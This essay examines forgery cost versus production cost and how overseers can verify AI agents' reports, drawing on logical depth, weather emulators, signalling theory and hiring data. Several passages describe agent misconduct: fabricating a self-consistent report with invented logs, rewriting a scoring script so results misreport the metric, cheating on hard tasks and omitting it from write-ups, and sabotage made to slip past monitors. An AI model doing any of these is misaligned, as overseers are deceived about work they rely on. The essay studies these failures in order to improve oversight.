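# When faking detailed evidence costs as much as doing the work, and what that means for checking AI work

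## What it means for evidence to be hard to fake

Evidence is hard to fake when a convincing imitation takes about as much work to produce as the genuine thing. This idea is old but mostly unstated. Tax inspectors ask for receipts as well as totals, and journal editors ask for data as well as conclusions, partly because a long, detailed record seems harder to invent than to produce honestly. People now apply the same reasoning to the work of AI systems, which often comes with pages of supporting detail. In this report, an *artifact* is anything a worker hands over as evidence of work, such as a log, a data set, a proof, a report or the output of a simulation. The *overseer* is the person, institution or program that decides whether to accept the work.

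### The argument from detail

The parts of a detailed artifact have to agree with each other. If someone actually did the work, the parts agree because one course of events produced them all. Someone faking the artifact has to make them agree, and that job grows faster than the artifact does. Ten parts make 45 pairs that might conflict, and a hundred parts make 4,950. Past some point, the easiest way to make all the parts agree is to do the work.

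The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an everyday example in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008). If you show a geologist a pebble and lie about which beach it came from, the geologist may know at once, because the rock is the wrong kind or has too little wear. The lie fails because of a connection between the pebble and its origin that the liar didn't know about. Connections between facts also force a liar to tell more lies. A man who invents a business trip soon has to invent a client, and then an excuse for why nobody can call his boss.

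The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), used a similar idea as a test for what exists. If it would take a substantial computation to give us the illusion of a thing, then the thing is real. His example is a planetarium. To project an authentic night sky, its computer has to use the astronomers' formulae and do the same calculation that would tell an observatory where to point its telescope, so faking the sky takes as much computation as predicting it.

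Deutsch also saw a limit, which is that complex detail can be copied from something else. A reflected face is as intricate as a real one, but nobody concludes that a second person is behind the mirror, because the reflection's complexity comes from the person in front of it. A worker can likewise fake logs with little effort by copying last year's and changing the dates. A substantial computation did produce those logs, but it wasn't the one the overseer asked for. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay raised a more practical objection, that most listeners never check. A story about a pebble that a geologist would quickly reject will convince nearly everyone else.

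### An agent and its forty pages

Suppose a hospital group wants to know which of twelve forecasting methods best predicts missed appointments. It gives the job to an *AI agent*, which Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code. The agent is to train each method five times on the hospital's records, for sixty runs in all. It returns a 40-page report containing nine tables, the code and sixty *logs*, which are time-stamped records that a program writes of its own actions as it runs. It may also provide its *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes before its answer. According to the report, method seven makes a fifth fewer errors than the current method. The overseer, an analyst at the hospital, could not repeat the work in a day.

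If the job had been shorter, the analyst could have watched it being done. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates agents by *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's work, that an agent should complete with a given probability, often 50%. In May 2026, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) provided an update in November. As Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At its 50% horizon an agent fails about as often as it succeeds, so somebody has to check the result. Checking is hardest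 on the kinds of work where agents are weakest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes steady gains on work that a program can check, whereas METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

People approve fewer of an AI agent's steps as they gain experience with it. Anthropic found that new users of its programming agent, Claude Code, let it act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, which Anthropic plausibly takes as a sign of active monitoring. But approving each step becomes less practical as the steps multiply, and an overseer who wasn't watching has only the output to check. *AI Agents Push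 Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors.

### Production, forgery and checking

*Production cost* (P) is the cost of making an artifact by doing the work it reports. *Forgery cost* (F) is the lowest cost of skipping that work and still making something this overseer would accept. *Checking cost* (C) is the overseer's cost of telling a genuine artifact from a forgery with a stated reliability, say 99 times in 100. The argument from detail is that F comes close to P when the artifact is detailed enough.

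P depends on who did the work. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete, so an analyst who thinks "this would have taken me three weeks" will usually overestimate P for an agent. F depends as much on the overseer as on the forger, because it is the effort needed to pass a particular check. Making a perfect copy may take far more. For example, a forged banknote takes less effort to make if it has to get past a barman in bad light than if it has to get past the central bank.

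The following figures for the hospital's report are invented. Each run costs $15 in computing, so sixty runs cost $900. Running the agent adds $100, which brings P to $1,000. The overseer's time costs $100 an hour.

| What the overseer does | Overseer spends | F | F as a share of P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims the summary and tables for 15 minutes | $25 | $2 | 0.2% |
| Spends three hours checking the tables against the logs | $300 | $20 | 2% |
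| Spends four hours reading the code, then repeats all sixty runs on the hospital's own records | $1,300 | about $1,000 | about 100% |

A forger can get forty plausible pages from a language model with one request, which is enough to satisfy a reader who skims. A reader who checks the tables against the logs is hardly more difficult to fool, even though sixty logs make 1,770 pairs. The forger writes a short program that generates sixty made-up final scores, works backwards from each score to a log with believable noise and time stamps, and then computes the tables from the logs. The parts all agree because they come from the same sixty numbers. This weakens the argument from detail, because agreement between the parts is hard to fake only where some part has to match something outside the forger's control.

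The expert in the bottom row introduces such a thing. With the same code, records, hardware and random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the chance elements in a run), a repeat run should reproduce every score to the last digit. Nobody will guess those digits, and the easiest way for a forger to get them is to do the actual work of running the code.

The expert needs to read the code, because a program that just prints stored numbers will reproduce them exactly. The expert also needs to insist on an exact match. Training runs vary, so an expert might reasonably accept a difference of half a percentage point, but the forger could then run each method once, invent four more scores close to each real one, and pay $280 instead of $1,000.

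C in this example is $1,300, which is more than P. The $25 for fifteen minutes of skimming doesn't count as C, because skimming can't distinguish a real report from a forged one with any useful reliability. At those prices, an overseer might as well run the study without the agent. The hospital would like a check that keeps F near $1,000 while lowering C to about $50. Whether such a check exists depends a great deal on the kind of artifact.

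C also recurs with each reader. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, points out that an author pays once to put an argument together, but every reader who wants to verify it pays again. If ten hospitals each check the report properly, together they spend $13,000 on a $1,000 study. Ma argues more broadly that science used to rely on the expense of producing a plausible paper as a rough filter, and that AI has lowered that expense without lowering the cost of verification to match. The filter was P, but F has collapsed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly reports an impression from daily use that AI systems seem to be getting better at making their output look good faster than at making it good, especially where checking is hard. It also reports that on very difficult tasks, agents quite commonly cheat and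 leave the cheating out of their write-ups.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes reviewers who skim as weighing the effort of checking against its benefit, which seems fair. It adds that a workflow can include a human who can't check anything without unreasonable effort.

Even people who try to check do poorly. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve people, of an agent that operates a web browser and displays its steps. In the first, participants and the agent together got the price comparison for an aquarium pass wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In the second, participants judged whether a finished answer was correct, and those who accepted a wrong one often explained that the agent's process had looked "reasonable". They found the fewest errors when using the flowchart, which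 focused most on process of the three summaries tested. In the third, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully change their accuracy, and when they missed an error they were more confident than before that the agent was right.

The samples are small, and the agent's errors were unintentional. But a reader who misses an unintentional error would also miss the same error if someone had planted it, so F against these readers was low. The flowchart result also suggests that more detail about process can lower F by giving readers a reason to stop checking.

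### Effort, origin and truth

Suppose F is close to P, and the overseer accepts the report for that reason. The report might then be evidence of *effort* (someone spent the resources), *origin* (a named process produced the result), or *truth* (the conclusion is right). People tend to confuse these, but any one of them can hold while the other two fail.

An agent can put in the full effort and still report a false result. Suppose it carries out all sixty runs but rewrites the scoring script so that a prediction counts as correct if the patient missed any appointment that month. It has spent the $900 of computing, but the numbers in the column don't come from the measure named at the top, and method seven is not the best. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built 500 alterations of this kind into software projects to see whether AI monitors would notice them.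 In one illustration, a program that should count only exact matches also counts answers of similar meaning as correct. They required every alteration to leave the project's existing tests passing, so an overseer who relied on those tests would have seen nothing wrong. *Misattribution* is reporting a real result as if it came from a different experiment, metric or run. *Fabrication* is reporting a result that no work produced, whether or not anyone meant to deceive.

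Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed a case where evidence had an authentic origin but none of the other properties that make it hard to fake. A participant asked the agent to order a pizza. The log recorded three items going into the shopping cart, and the participant read and believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. The log was authentic in that the agent wrote it during that run, but it was wrong, and a line of text takes almost no effort to write.

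Engineers can make this sort of authenticity very secure. A *cryptographic hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string. If the hospital's server stores the hash of each log the moment a run ends, any later edit to the log will show. That strengthens the log's *provenance*, the traceable link from a reported result to the process that produced it. A log with strong provenance can still contain lines that were already false when the server took the hash.

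A conclusion can also be true even if the agent didn't do the work. The agent might run nothing, recall that methods like number seven tend to win such comparisons, make up the tables, and happen to be right. The hospital would then adopt the best method based on fabricated evidence.

How much this matters depends on the decision at hand. A finance office settling the computing bill needs only evidence of effort. The analyst needs the truth about missed appointments, and evidence that is hard to fake gives her only part of it in a report like this one. It can show that sixty runs took place and produced these scores, but even genuine logs wouldn't show whether five years of old records are a good guide to next year's patients.

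## Long computations and simulation outputs

*Complexity in the Universe*, by the physicist Charles Bennett, defines an object's *logical depth* as roughly the number of computing steps in its most plausible history. By this measure a fossil, which is hard to explain except as the product of a long evolution, is deeper than a heap of broken glass, which a hammer can produce. Logical depth is the closest theoretical counterpart to the argument from detail. If an overseer could establish that a log or simulation output was deep, that record itself would be evidence of a long computation, whatever the worker said about it.

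### The shortest program and its running time

Any digital object, such as a photograph or a table of results, is a string of ones and zeros, and many programs can print the same string. The length of the shortest such program is the string's *Kolmogorov complexity*. Bennett treats each program as a possible explanation of the string and the shortest as the most plausible, because every extra bit in a program is an extra assumption. The running time of the shortest program is then the number of steps in the string's most plausible history.

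A million repeated zeros have a very short program ("print 0 a million times"), which finishes almost at once. A million random digits have no short program. Their shortest program has to contain the digits themselves, which takes about 3.3 million bits, but it also runs fast. Both strings are shallow because their shortest programs finish quickly. The second million digits of pi look just as random, but a short program can produce them by computing pi, discarding the first million digits and printing the next million. Bennett knew of no program for them that was both short and fast, so the string may be deep, though he adds that nobody has proved it. Even if the string is deep, it would be evidence of only seconds of work, because a modern laptop can calculate the digits in that time.

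The running time of the shortest program is an unstable measure by itself, since a program one bit longer might run a million times faster. Bennett therefore uses two numbers. In his post *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, he calls an object *d-deep with s bits of significance* if every program that computes it in less than time d is compressible by at least s bits. A program is compressible by s bits if a program s bits shorter prints that program's code.

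The first million digits of pi show why this definition considers compressibility. A 3.3-million-bit program can print them quickly, but the short pi calculation, plus a few instructions, could generate that program, so it is compressible by nearly 3.3 million bits. Using the print program to explain the digits is like saying that somebody typed a million digits at random and happened to hit pi. The print program for a truly random string has no such shorter source, so this objection doesn't apply to it.

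In Bennett's comparison, a significance of 20 bits means that a fast origin for the object is less likely than tossing 20 tails in a row, which has about one chance in a million. He tried several versions of the definition, some based on probability and some on program length. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) compares them and cites his proof that the main two give the same time and only slightly different values of s.

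s can't be much more than the length of a computation's output, however long the computation takes, because a program that just prints the output is only slightly longer than the output itself. A forger has an even chance of guessing a yes-or-no answer, even if it took a year to compute. The sixty scores in the hospital's report, at three digits each, come to about 600 bits. Bennett said that depth is reasonably robust only for messages longer than the simple programs used in his proofs, which are typically a few thousand bits. So the theory isn't useful for the scores alone, although it might be for the full logs.

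### The slow growth law

Bennett's *slow growth law* is also relevant to an overseer. He proved that a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and that a fast process with a random element can do so only with low probability.

To prove this, suppose x is shallow, so that some fast program p prints it and p can't be compressed by as much as s bits. Now suppose a fast process F, which takes k bits to describe, turns x into y. Running p and then F is a fast way to make y. This combined program can be compressed by at most about s + k bits, because compressing it further would give a way to compress p by s bits. So at any higher significance, y is no deeper than the time it takes to run p and F. Letting F toss coins makes little difference, since only about one random string in a thousand can be compressed by ten bits. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth*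 (2024) gives a more direct proof than earlier ones.

In *The Fabric of Reality*, Deutsch uses a similar link between computation and evidence to test what exists. He counts a thing as real if faking it would take "a substantial amount of computation". He developed the test from a story about the writer Samuel Johnson, who kicked a rock to answer a philosopher's denial of matter. If Johnson's foot had rebounded every time he stretched out his leg, a one-line program could have produced the illusion. To fake an actual rock, a program would have to track the rock's position and weight, how firmly it was lodged, and whether somebody else had just kicked it away.

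Bennett infers that a long process took place, rather than that a thing exists, as Deutsch does. For Bennett, an object is deep only if no shortcut leads to it from a concise description, including any shortcut that wasn't used. An old rock contains isotopes that show its age, but the rock is shallow if a computer could quickly simulate the aging. Similarly, a supercomputer's output may have taken a month to produce and still be shallow, because there is a faster method that the people running it didn't know about. A high production cost P therefore doesn't guarantee depth.

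### Copies, recipes and hurried checkers

Copying a deep object barely changes its depth. In Bennett's example, a single bacterium in a flask of sterile nutrient soon fills it with descendants, but the full flask is only slightly more complex than the first bacterium. The slow growth law therefore doesn't prevent a forger who already has something deep, such as last year's logs, from copying it. In *Measuring Complexity*, Szabo (1994) similarly notes that a cow's DNA is as deep as a California condor's, but a billion other cows carry much the same DNA. Szabo adds that depth measures the work that went into a thing, and that it is a mistake to call something valuable because it took a lot of work to produce.

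A deep object also makes its surroundings deep. Bennett found the pull-tab of a beer can outside a conference hotel and remarked that it probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that brewed the beer. By the same reasoning, a report with one real simulation and nineteen invented ones is deep as a whole.

Bennett calls an object *ambitious* if a computer that receives it as input will work for a long time and then stop, but the object contains no evidence that anyone has run the computation. The hospital's training code and list of random seeds are ambitious. For given records and hardware, they determine every digit of all sixty runs, but an agent can write them in minutes. An overseer who wants evidence of work needs something that comes only from finishing it, such as the answer to a hash puzzle or a cryptographic proof that a program ran.

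An overseer also can't easily measure depth. To prove that an object is d-deep, a checker would have to try every program that could finish within time d, pick out those that print the object, and show that a shorter program can generate each of them. Bennett says this takes exponential effort, so the checking effort C would be far larger than P for anything of useful length. In general, nobody can prove that an object is shallow. What looks like noise might be the output of a short program that runs for a century, and no general method can predict whether a program will ever stop.

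*Feasible Depth* (Doty and Moser, 2007) defines more manageable kinds of depth by considering weaker machines. One kind applies to finite-state machines, which have a fixed amount of memory, and obeys its own slow growth law. But the deep sequence the paper constructs consists of random blocks, each repeated many times. Only a machine with enough memory to store a block can compress the sequence easily. Depth of this kind is evidence only against forgers whose machines are as limited as those in the definition, so it is of little use against someone with a laptop.

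A checker with limited time also misses real structure. A *pseudorandom generator* stretches a short seed into a long string that, if standard assumptions in cryptography hold, no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines information relative to an observer's computing budget, T. *Time-bounded entropy* is the part of the data that looks random to that observer, and *epiplexity* is the structure the observer can find. So a forger who knows T has to imitate only the epiplexity, and can fill in the rest with noise that takes little compute to generate.

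### Weather forecasts at a thousandth of the energy

Weather forecasting shows how little computation a good approximation can take. A *numerical weather forecast* starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, divides the globe into a grid, and solves the equations for air, heat and moisture step by step in every cell. An *emulator* is a model trained on past results to give approximately the same answer without solving the equations. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs both a physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), and a trained one, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS).

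ECMWF began running an AIFS *ensemble*, a set of 51 slightly varied forecasts, on 1 July 2025. It reported that the ensemble runs more than 10 times faster than the physics-based system and uses about 1,000 times less energy (ECMWF, 2025). It had reported the same energy saving in February for the single-forecast version (ECMWF, 2025). A single AI forecast takes less than a minute on one graphics processor, according to ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS*.

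Suppose a shipping company pays a contractor for physics-based forecasts, and the contractor runs AIFS instead. Counting only energy, F is about 0.1% of P. Part of that saving comes from delivering less detail, because the AIFS ensemble has a resolution of 31 km and the physics-based IFS ensemble 9 km. As a rule of thumb, the energy a physics model uses rises with the cube of its resolution, since a finer grid has more cells in both horizontal directions and needs shorter time steps. A physics run at 31 km would then use about a fortieth of the energy of one at 9 km, and AIFS's advantage at equal resolution would be nearer 25-fold than 1,000-fold. If the company accepts coarse maps, however, the contractor saves the full amount.

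The company might even get better forecasts. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, compared the two ensembles over a year and found that AIFS improved on IFS by up to 25% for conditions in the upper air. It was also better at predicting temperature near the ground, but worse for wind there. During a heatwave in France on 30 April 2025, AIFS came closer than IFS to the measured temperatures, even one day ahead. Two weeks earlier, Storm Hans had dropped up to 446 mm of rain on the southern Alps in 24 hours. Both systems underestimated the peak, AIFS apparently by more.

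So a forecast can be accurate even when its description misstates how much work went into it and how it was produced. AIFS also shows that Deutsch's planetarium example depends heavily on the display being authentic, because the calculation may be far smaller if the audience will accept an approximate sky.

### Where the computation went

None of this breaks the slow growth law, because AIFS doesn't start from shallow materials. ECMWF trained the ensemble on 38 years of *reanalysis* data (reconstructions of past weather that combine observations with a physics-based model) and eight years of analyses from IFS. Producing this data took a great deal of physics computing before training began. Training then produced 229 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine what the model predicts. Every new forecast also starts from initial conditions that ECMWF works out with physics-based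 methods.

This matters because of the s + k bits in the proof. At 32 bits each, the parameters take up about 7.3 billion bits. Counting them as part of the process F makes k so large that the law rules out very little, but if they count as part of the input, the input may already be deep. After a talk, the physicist Andy Albrecht asked Bennett about a version of this problem, in which an operating system prints the human genome whenever someone presses H. Bennett replied that the operating system should count as part of the program, because otherwise the machine could not fairly be called a simple computer.

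A trained emulator is analogous to what Bennett calls a *wise* object. A wise object is deep, and a large and interesting family of other deep objects is shallow relative to it, which means that a short, fast program can produce them with its help. His examples are mathematical, such as a complete list of answers to a class of hard problems. An emulator similarly lets a computer quickly produce many outputs that look as if they took a long computation. This is only an analogy, because nobody has proved that the parameters of AIFS or the forecasts of IFS are deep, and AIFS does not reproduce IFS forecasts exactly.

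Training the model also takes energy, but only once. Suppose, as an invented figure, that it took as much as 500 physics forecasts. ECMWF runs the ensemble four times a day, which makes 204 forecasts, so the energy saved would cover the training within three days. Over a year, an average AIFS forecast, including its share of the training, would use less than 1% as much energy as a physics forecast. The dishonest contractor doesn't need to train the model, because ECMWF publishes it with instructions for use. ECMWF's *aifs ens 2.0* also points users to the finished forecasts, which are free.

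An emulator makes forgery cheap only if enough genuine runs already exist to train it. If a company commissions a kind of simulation that nobody has run before, a forger must first run it many times to get training data, and may spend more than P. Once a public archive holds thousands of honest runs, the same forgery may cost almost nothing.

### Checking a simulation

A meteorologist might recognize an emulator by its flaws. Lang and Magnusson list several for the AIFS ensemble, including odd pressure values near mountains, traces of rain in deserts, false cold spells around the Red Sea and blocky clouds. But developers have good reason to remove such flaws. Earlier emulators made overly smooth maps because their training minimized the mean squared error, which favors a blurred average over a sharp guess. *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) says the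 single-forecast version was trained this way. For the ensemble, ECMWF switched to a score that rewards realistic variation. AIFS version 2 entered service on 12 May 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). Its ensemble keeps certain variables within set bounds to make them more physically consistent. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that it also predicts waves and additional conditions on land.

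Checkers can test any emulator's output against the laws of physics. The total mass of dry air, for instance, should stay constant from one forecast map to the next, because dry air is neither created nor destroyed. Checking a *conservation law* like this takes little more than addition, but a forger can easily pass the check by rescaling each map until the totals agree.

Relations between variables are harder to adjust afterwards. In ECMWF's comparison of two-day forecasts for Storm Éowyn, which struck in January 2025, AIFS and IFS predicted similar minimum pressures of around 935 to 940 hectopascals, but the strongest winds were 33 metres per second in AIFS and 46 in IFS. Winds that weak around such a deep low might make an expert suspicious, but they wouldn't prove that the output was faked, because a genuine physics simulation on a coarse grid can also underestimate peak winds.

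A stricter test is to measure the *equation residual*, which is the difference between the two sides of the equations when the checker substitutes the reported solution. For some problems this takes far less computation than finding the solution. The standard method for solving 100,000 linear equations in 100,000 unknowns takes about 670 trillion arithmetic operations, while checking a proposed solution takes about 20 billion, roughly 33,000 times fewer. Unless the equations are unusually sensitive to small errors, a tiny residual shows that the answer is nearly right, regardless of who found it or how.

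Residuals are less helpful for a simulation that advances in small time steps. Checking a step often takes about as much computation as running it, and the checker needs the results of every step. A weather model may save maps hours apart, which leaves out most of its steps because each covers only minutes of simulated time.

The overseer can instead rerun the whole simulation and compare the final digits, but weather is *chaotic*, meaning tiny differences grow exponentially. The same thing happens when a number x between 0 and 1 is repeatedly replaced with 4x(1 − x). The difference between two nearby starting numbers roughly doubles with each step. If they start one part in 10^16 apart, which is about the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic, the two sequences no longer resemble each other after about 53 steps.

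Chaos makes an exact match very strong evidence. Even an excellent approximation will get the last digits wrong, so a forger has to do the real calculation, with the same rounding, to get them right. But an honest contractor can also fail this test, because a different processor, or a parallel program that adds the same numbers in another order, may round differently. The rerun then ends in different weather. Members of the AIFS ensemble also differ because of random noise, so repeating one of its forecasts exactly requires the original random seed as well.

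If the overseer accepts any weather that looks statistically similar, an emulator will pass. Short reruns are a better compromise. The worker saves the complete state of the simulation every ten steps, and the overseer restarts from one saved state, runs ten steps and compares the result with the next saved state. In the arithmetic example, a rounding difference grows about a thousandfold over ten steps, to one part in 10^13, so two machines that both ran the simulation would still agree to about twelve digits. An emulator's errors would be many orders of magnitude larger. This takes a lot of storage, and it checks only the stretches that the overseer reruns.

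A rerun of any length tests whether the program produced the output, but not whether its equations describe the atmosphere well. The shipping company can find that out by waiting a week and comparing the forecast with the weather, but someone who buys a fifty-year climate projection has no comparable check.

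## Costly signals and what cheap writing does to them

An overseer can check a simulation by rerunning it, but can't check a job application or a project proposal that way. Readers have long judged such documents partly by how much effort the writer seems to have made. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence worked out when this makes sense, using the example of education, which a worker might pay for to impress employers even if it taught nothing useful.

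### When a signal separates good senders from bad

Suppose the hospital will hire a contractor for its forecasting job only if the contractor sends a detailed plan. Getting the job is worth $500 to a contractor. A capable contractor can write a convincing plan for $200, but an incapable one would have to learn the subject first, bringing the cost to $800. The capable contractor gains $300 by writing the plan and the incapable one would lose $300, so only capable contractors write plans. This meets Spence's condition for an informative signal, which is that only good senders profit from sending it.

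The table keeps the $500 benefit and changes the costs. All the figures are invented.

| Cost of a plan to a capable contractor | Cost to an incapable one | Who sends a plan | What the hospital learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | $800 | Only the capable | Who is capable |
| $10 | $600 | Only the capable | Who is capable |
| $450 | $450 | Both | Nothing |
| $600 | $1,200 | Neither | Nothing |

Whether a plan is informative depends on how the senders differ, so a $10 plan can be informative and a $450 plan useless. Senders can differ in what they gain as well as in what the plan costs them. If the plan costs everyone $200, but the hospital would dismiss an incapable contractor after paying them $100 for a week's work, only capable contractors will write one.

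To deliver a report of finished work, an honest contractor pays the production cost P and a dishonest one pays the forgery cost F. Suppose the hospital pays $1,500 for the sixty runs, which cost $1,000 to do. An honest contractor keeps $500, while one who forges the report for a reader who skims spends $2 and keeps $1,498. If the hospital repeats every run, forging saves nothing, and a contractor who can do the work may as well do it. The honest report costs $1,000 in both cases, so its cost can't be what makes it trustworthy.

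### The handicap principle

Biologists have long disputed the same point. Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975 that a peacock's tail is a believable sign of quality because it is a handicap that only a bird in excellent condition can bear. He later argued that waste keeps animal signals honest in general, an idea known as the *handicap principle*. Many biologists doubted it until 1990, when Alan Grafen published mathematical models in which males choose how much to advertise and females judge them by their advertising. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right, because honest advertising was stable in these models if a small increase in it harmed a poor-quality male more than a good one.

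Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argued in 2020 that Grafen had misread his own result. His condition, like Spence's, concerns how costs differ between senders and doesn't require waste. The higher-quality male in such a model is more efficient, because he gives up less survival for each extra mating. In other theorists' models, honest signals cost almost nothing to send, because the potential cost of lying deters liars. The house sparrow's black throat patch is a standard but disputed example. It takes little pigment to grow, but a weak bird with a large patch may have to fight stronger birds.

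Part of this dispute is about words, since some biologists call any signal that meets Grafen's condition a handicap. Elaborate ornaments also often do burden the animals that carry them. But Penn and Számadó seem to me to have the better case when they deny that waste by itself makes a signal honest.

Asking for longer reports therefore helps an overseer only if they are harder to write for a worker who skipped the work than for one who did it. Puzzles designed to take effort are an exception, because they are meant to prove that effort was spent.

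### Cover letters on Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs and workers apply with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted there between January 2021 and July 2024, and the 2.7 million applications for them.

A language model scored a large share of the proposals to measure how well workers had tailored them, giving each 0 to 2 on nine criteria. Five criteria measured tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job post and understood how complex the task was. The other four covered general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. Tailoring counted double, but a proposal got no tailoring credit if it differed by less than 4% from another by the same worker. The final scores ran from 0 to 18. On a small sample, the model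 disagreed with human readers no more than they disagreed with each other.

Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by $25.67, when the average price was about $149. Employers had good reason to favor higher scores, because workers who spent longer on their proposals scored higher and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The score was informative even though the average application took only about a minute and a half.

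In April 2023 the site gave some paying members a tool that writes a tailored proposal at the click of a button.

| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 18 | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Price cut worth as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Did a higher score predict a five-star job? | Yes | No |

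Proposals written with the tool had an average score of 11.88, and those with higher scores tended to have taken less time. Scores varied more than before, so the proposals had not all become alike. Employers could still see which proposals were better, but they could no longer learn much about the workers from this.

Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on who gets hired using a model in which more able workers find it easier to write tailored proposals. They fitted it to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated a market without proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. Reputation and other visible characteristics couldn't make up for the missing proposals, because they explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. Able workers also tended to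 have higher costs, which made it harder for them to compete on price.

The model estimates these workers' ability from their prices and the time they spent on applications, and nobody tested it directly. The 19% figure also comes from a simulation that removes the signal entirely, whereas real employers still gave it some weight in 2024.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the tool's effects using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. Only some membership plans included the tool, so they could compare workers with and without access. They measured tailoring by the keyword overlap between the cover letter and the job post. Using the tool raised this overlap by 1.31 standard deviations, with the largest gains among workers whose earlier letters were the least tailored.

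After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51.8%. It also fell for letters written without the tool. Employers couldn't tell which letters were written with it, so workers who still tailored their own got less credit for doing so. The correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores on the site rose by 22%. Reputation is harder to fake than a letter, but relying on it favors established workers over newcomers, and judging by Galdin and Silbert's 3% figure, it appears to be a poor guide to ability.

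Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, though they consider this result preliminary. It doesn't contradict the simulated 5% fall in wages, because the simulation is of a market where letters have become worthless, and workers used the tool for only 16.8% of letters after its launch.

### When AI sharpens a signal

When writing gets easier, a signal can also become more informative. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that the result depends on whether AI improves experts' applications more than novices'. Suppose an expert's application scores 7 out of 10 without AI and a novice's scores 4. If AI adds one point to the expert's application and four to the novice's, both score 8 and the employer can't tell them apart. If it adds three points to the expert's and one to the novice's, the gap grows from three points to five.

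Bo Cowgill discussed both possibilities in Benzell and Fradkin's podcast episode of the same name. He said the gap might grow in AI art, because a trained artist knows how to describe a good picture to the program. He also suggested that AI is more likely to weaken a signal when the test has a low ceiling, since strong candidates then have little room to improve.

In the team's 2023 experiment, people with experience in either data science or consulting wrote one job pitch in their own field and one in a field they didn't know, then revised them with ChatGPT. Evaluators with hiring experience, who knew which applicants had access to AI, tried to pick out the real experts. They were 4% to 9% less accurate, depending on the measure, when applicants had access to AI. ChatGPT had improved the weak pitches a great deal and the strong ones only slightly. An experiment with business pitches gave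 similar results. The effect is modest, and it may differ in real hiring because the participants were paid research subjects using an early model.

Galdin and Silbert also point to the sender's motive. An employer who uses AI to write a clearer job description wants to inform workers, and making writing easier helps both sides. Applicants in a crowded market want to persuade, so they all use AI to look as good as possible.

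Reports by AI agents are probably a case where AI makes the signal less informative, because a language model can produce the entire report for a worker who has no results but only adds some polish for a worker who has real ones.

### Effort as a filter in peer review

The rough filter that Ma described in science depends on the assumption that nobody would spend forty hours on experiments, figures and formatting for an idea they didn't believe in. It is wasteful, but it gives unknown researchers a chance that a filter based on reputation would not.

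At one machine-learning conference, a bad paper got past several reviewers because it looked like a lot of work. It had dense mathematics and a large codebase, but the results were *hardcoded*, meaning that they were written into the program instead of computed by it. The reviewers knew they didn't fully understand the mathematics but assumed the fault was theirs, and they only glanced at the code. Another reviewer took about an hour to decide that the results were wrong and not just confusing, then showed the others specific hardcoded results. The paper was not published.

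This is one reviewer's account, so we can't tell from it how common such papers are, but it shows how difficult material can mislead a reader. The mathematics made the paper look as if hard work had gone into it. It also raised C, the effort needed to check the paper, which discouraged the reviewers from finding out whether that was true.

### Bug reports to curl

The curl project has had the same problem on a larger scale. Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. In 2019 the project began paying rewards for reports of *vulnerabilities*, flaws that an attacker could exploit. By July 2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine reports.

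Language models then made convincing reports easy to fake. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, analyzed one such report in his talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The report included output from a debugger, a tool for inspecting a program as it runs, and the contents of the processor's registers. Both were made up, the crash didn't happen, and the function supposedly at fault didn't exist.

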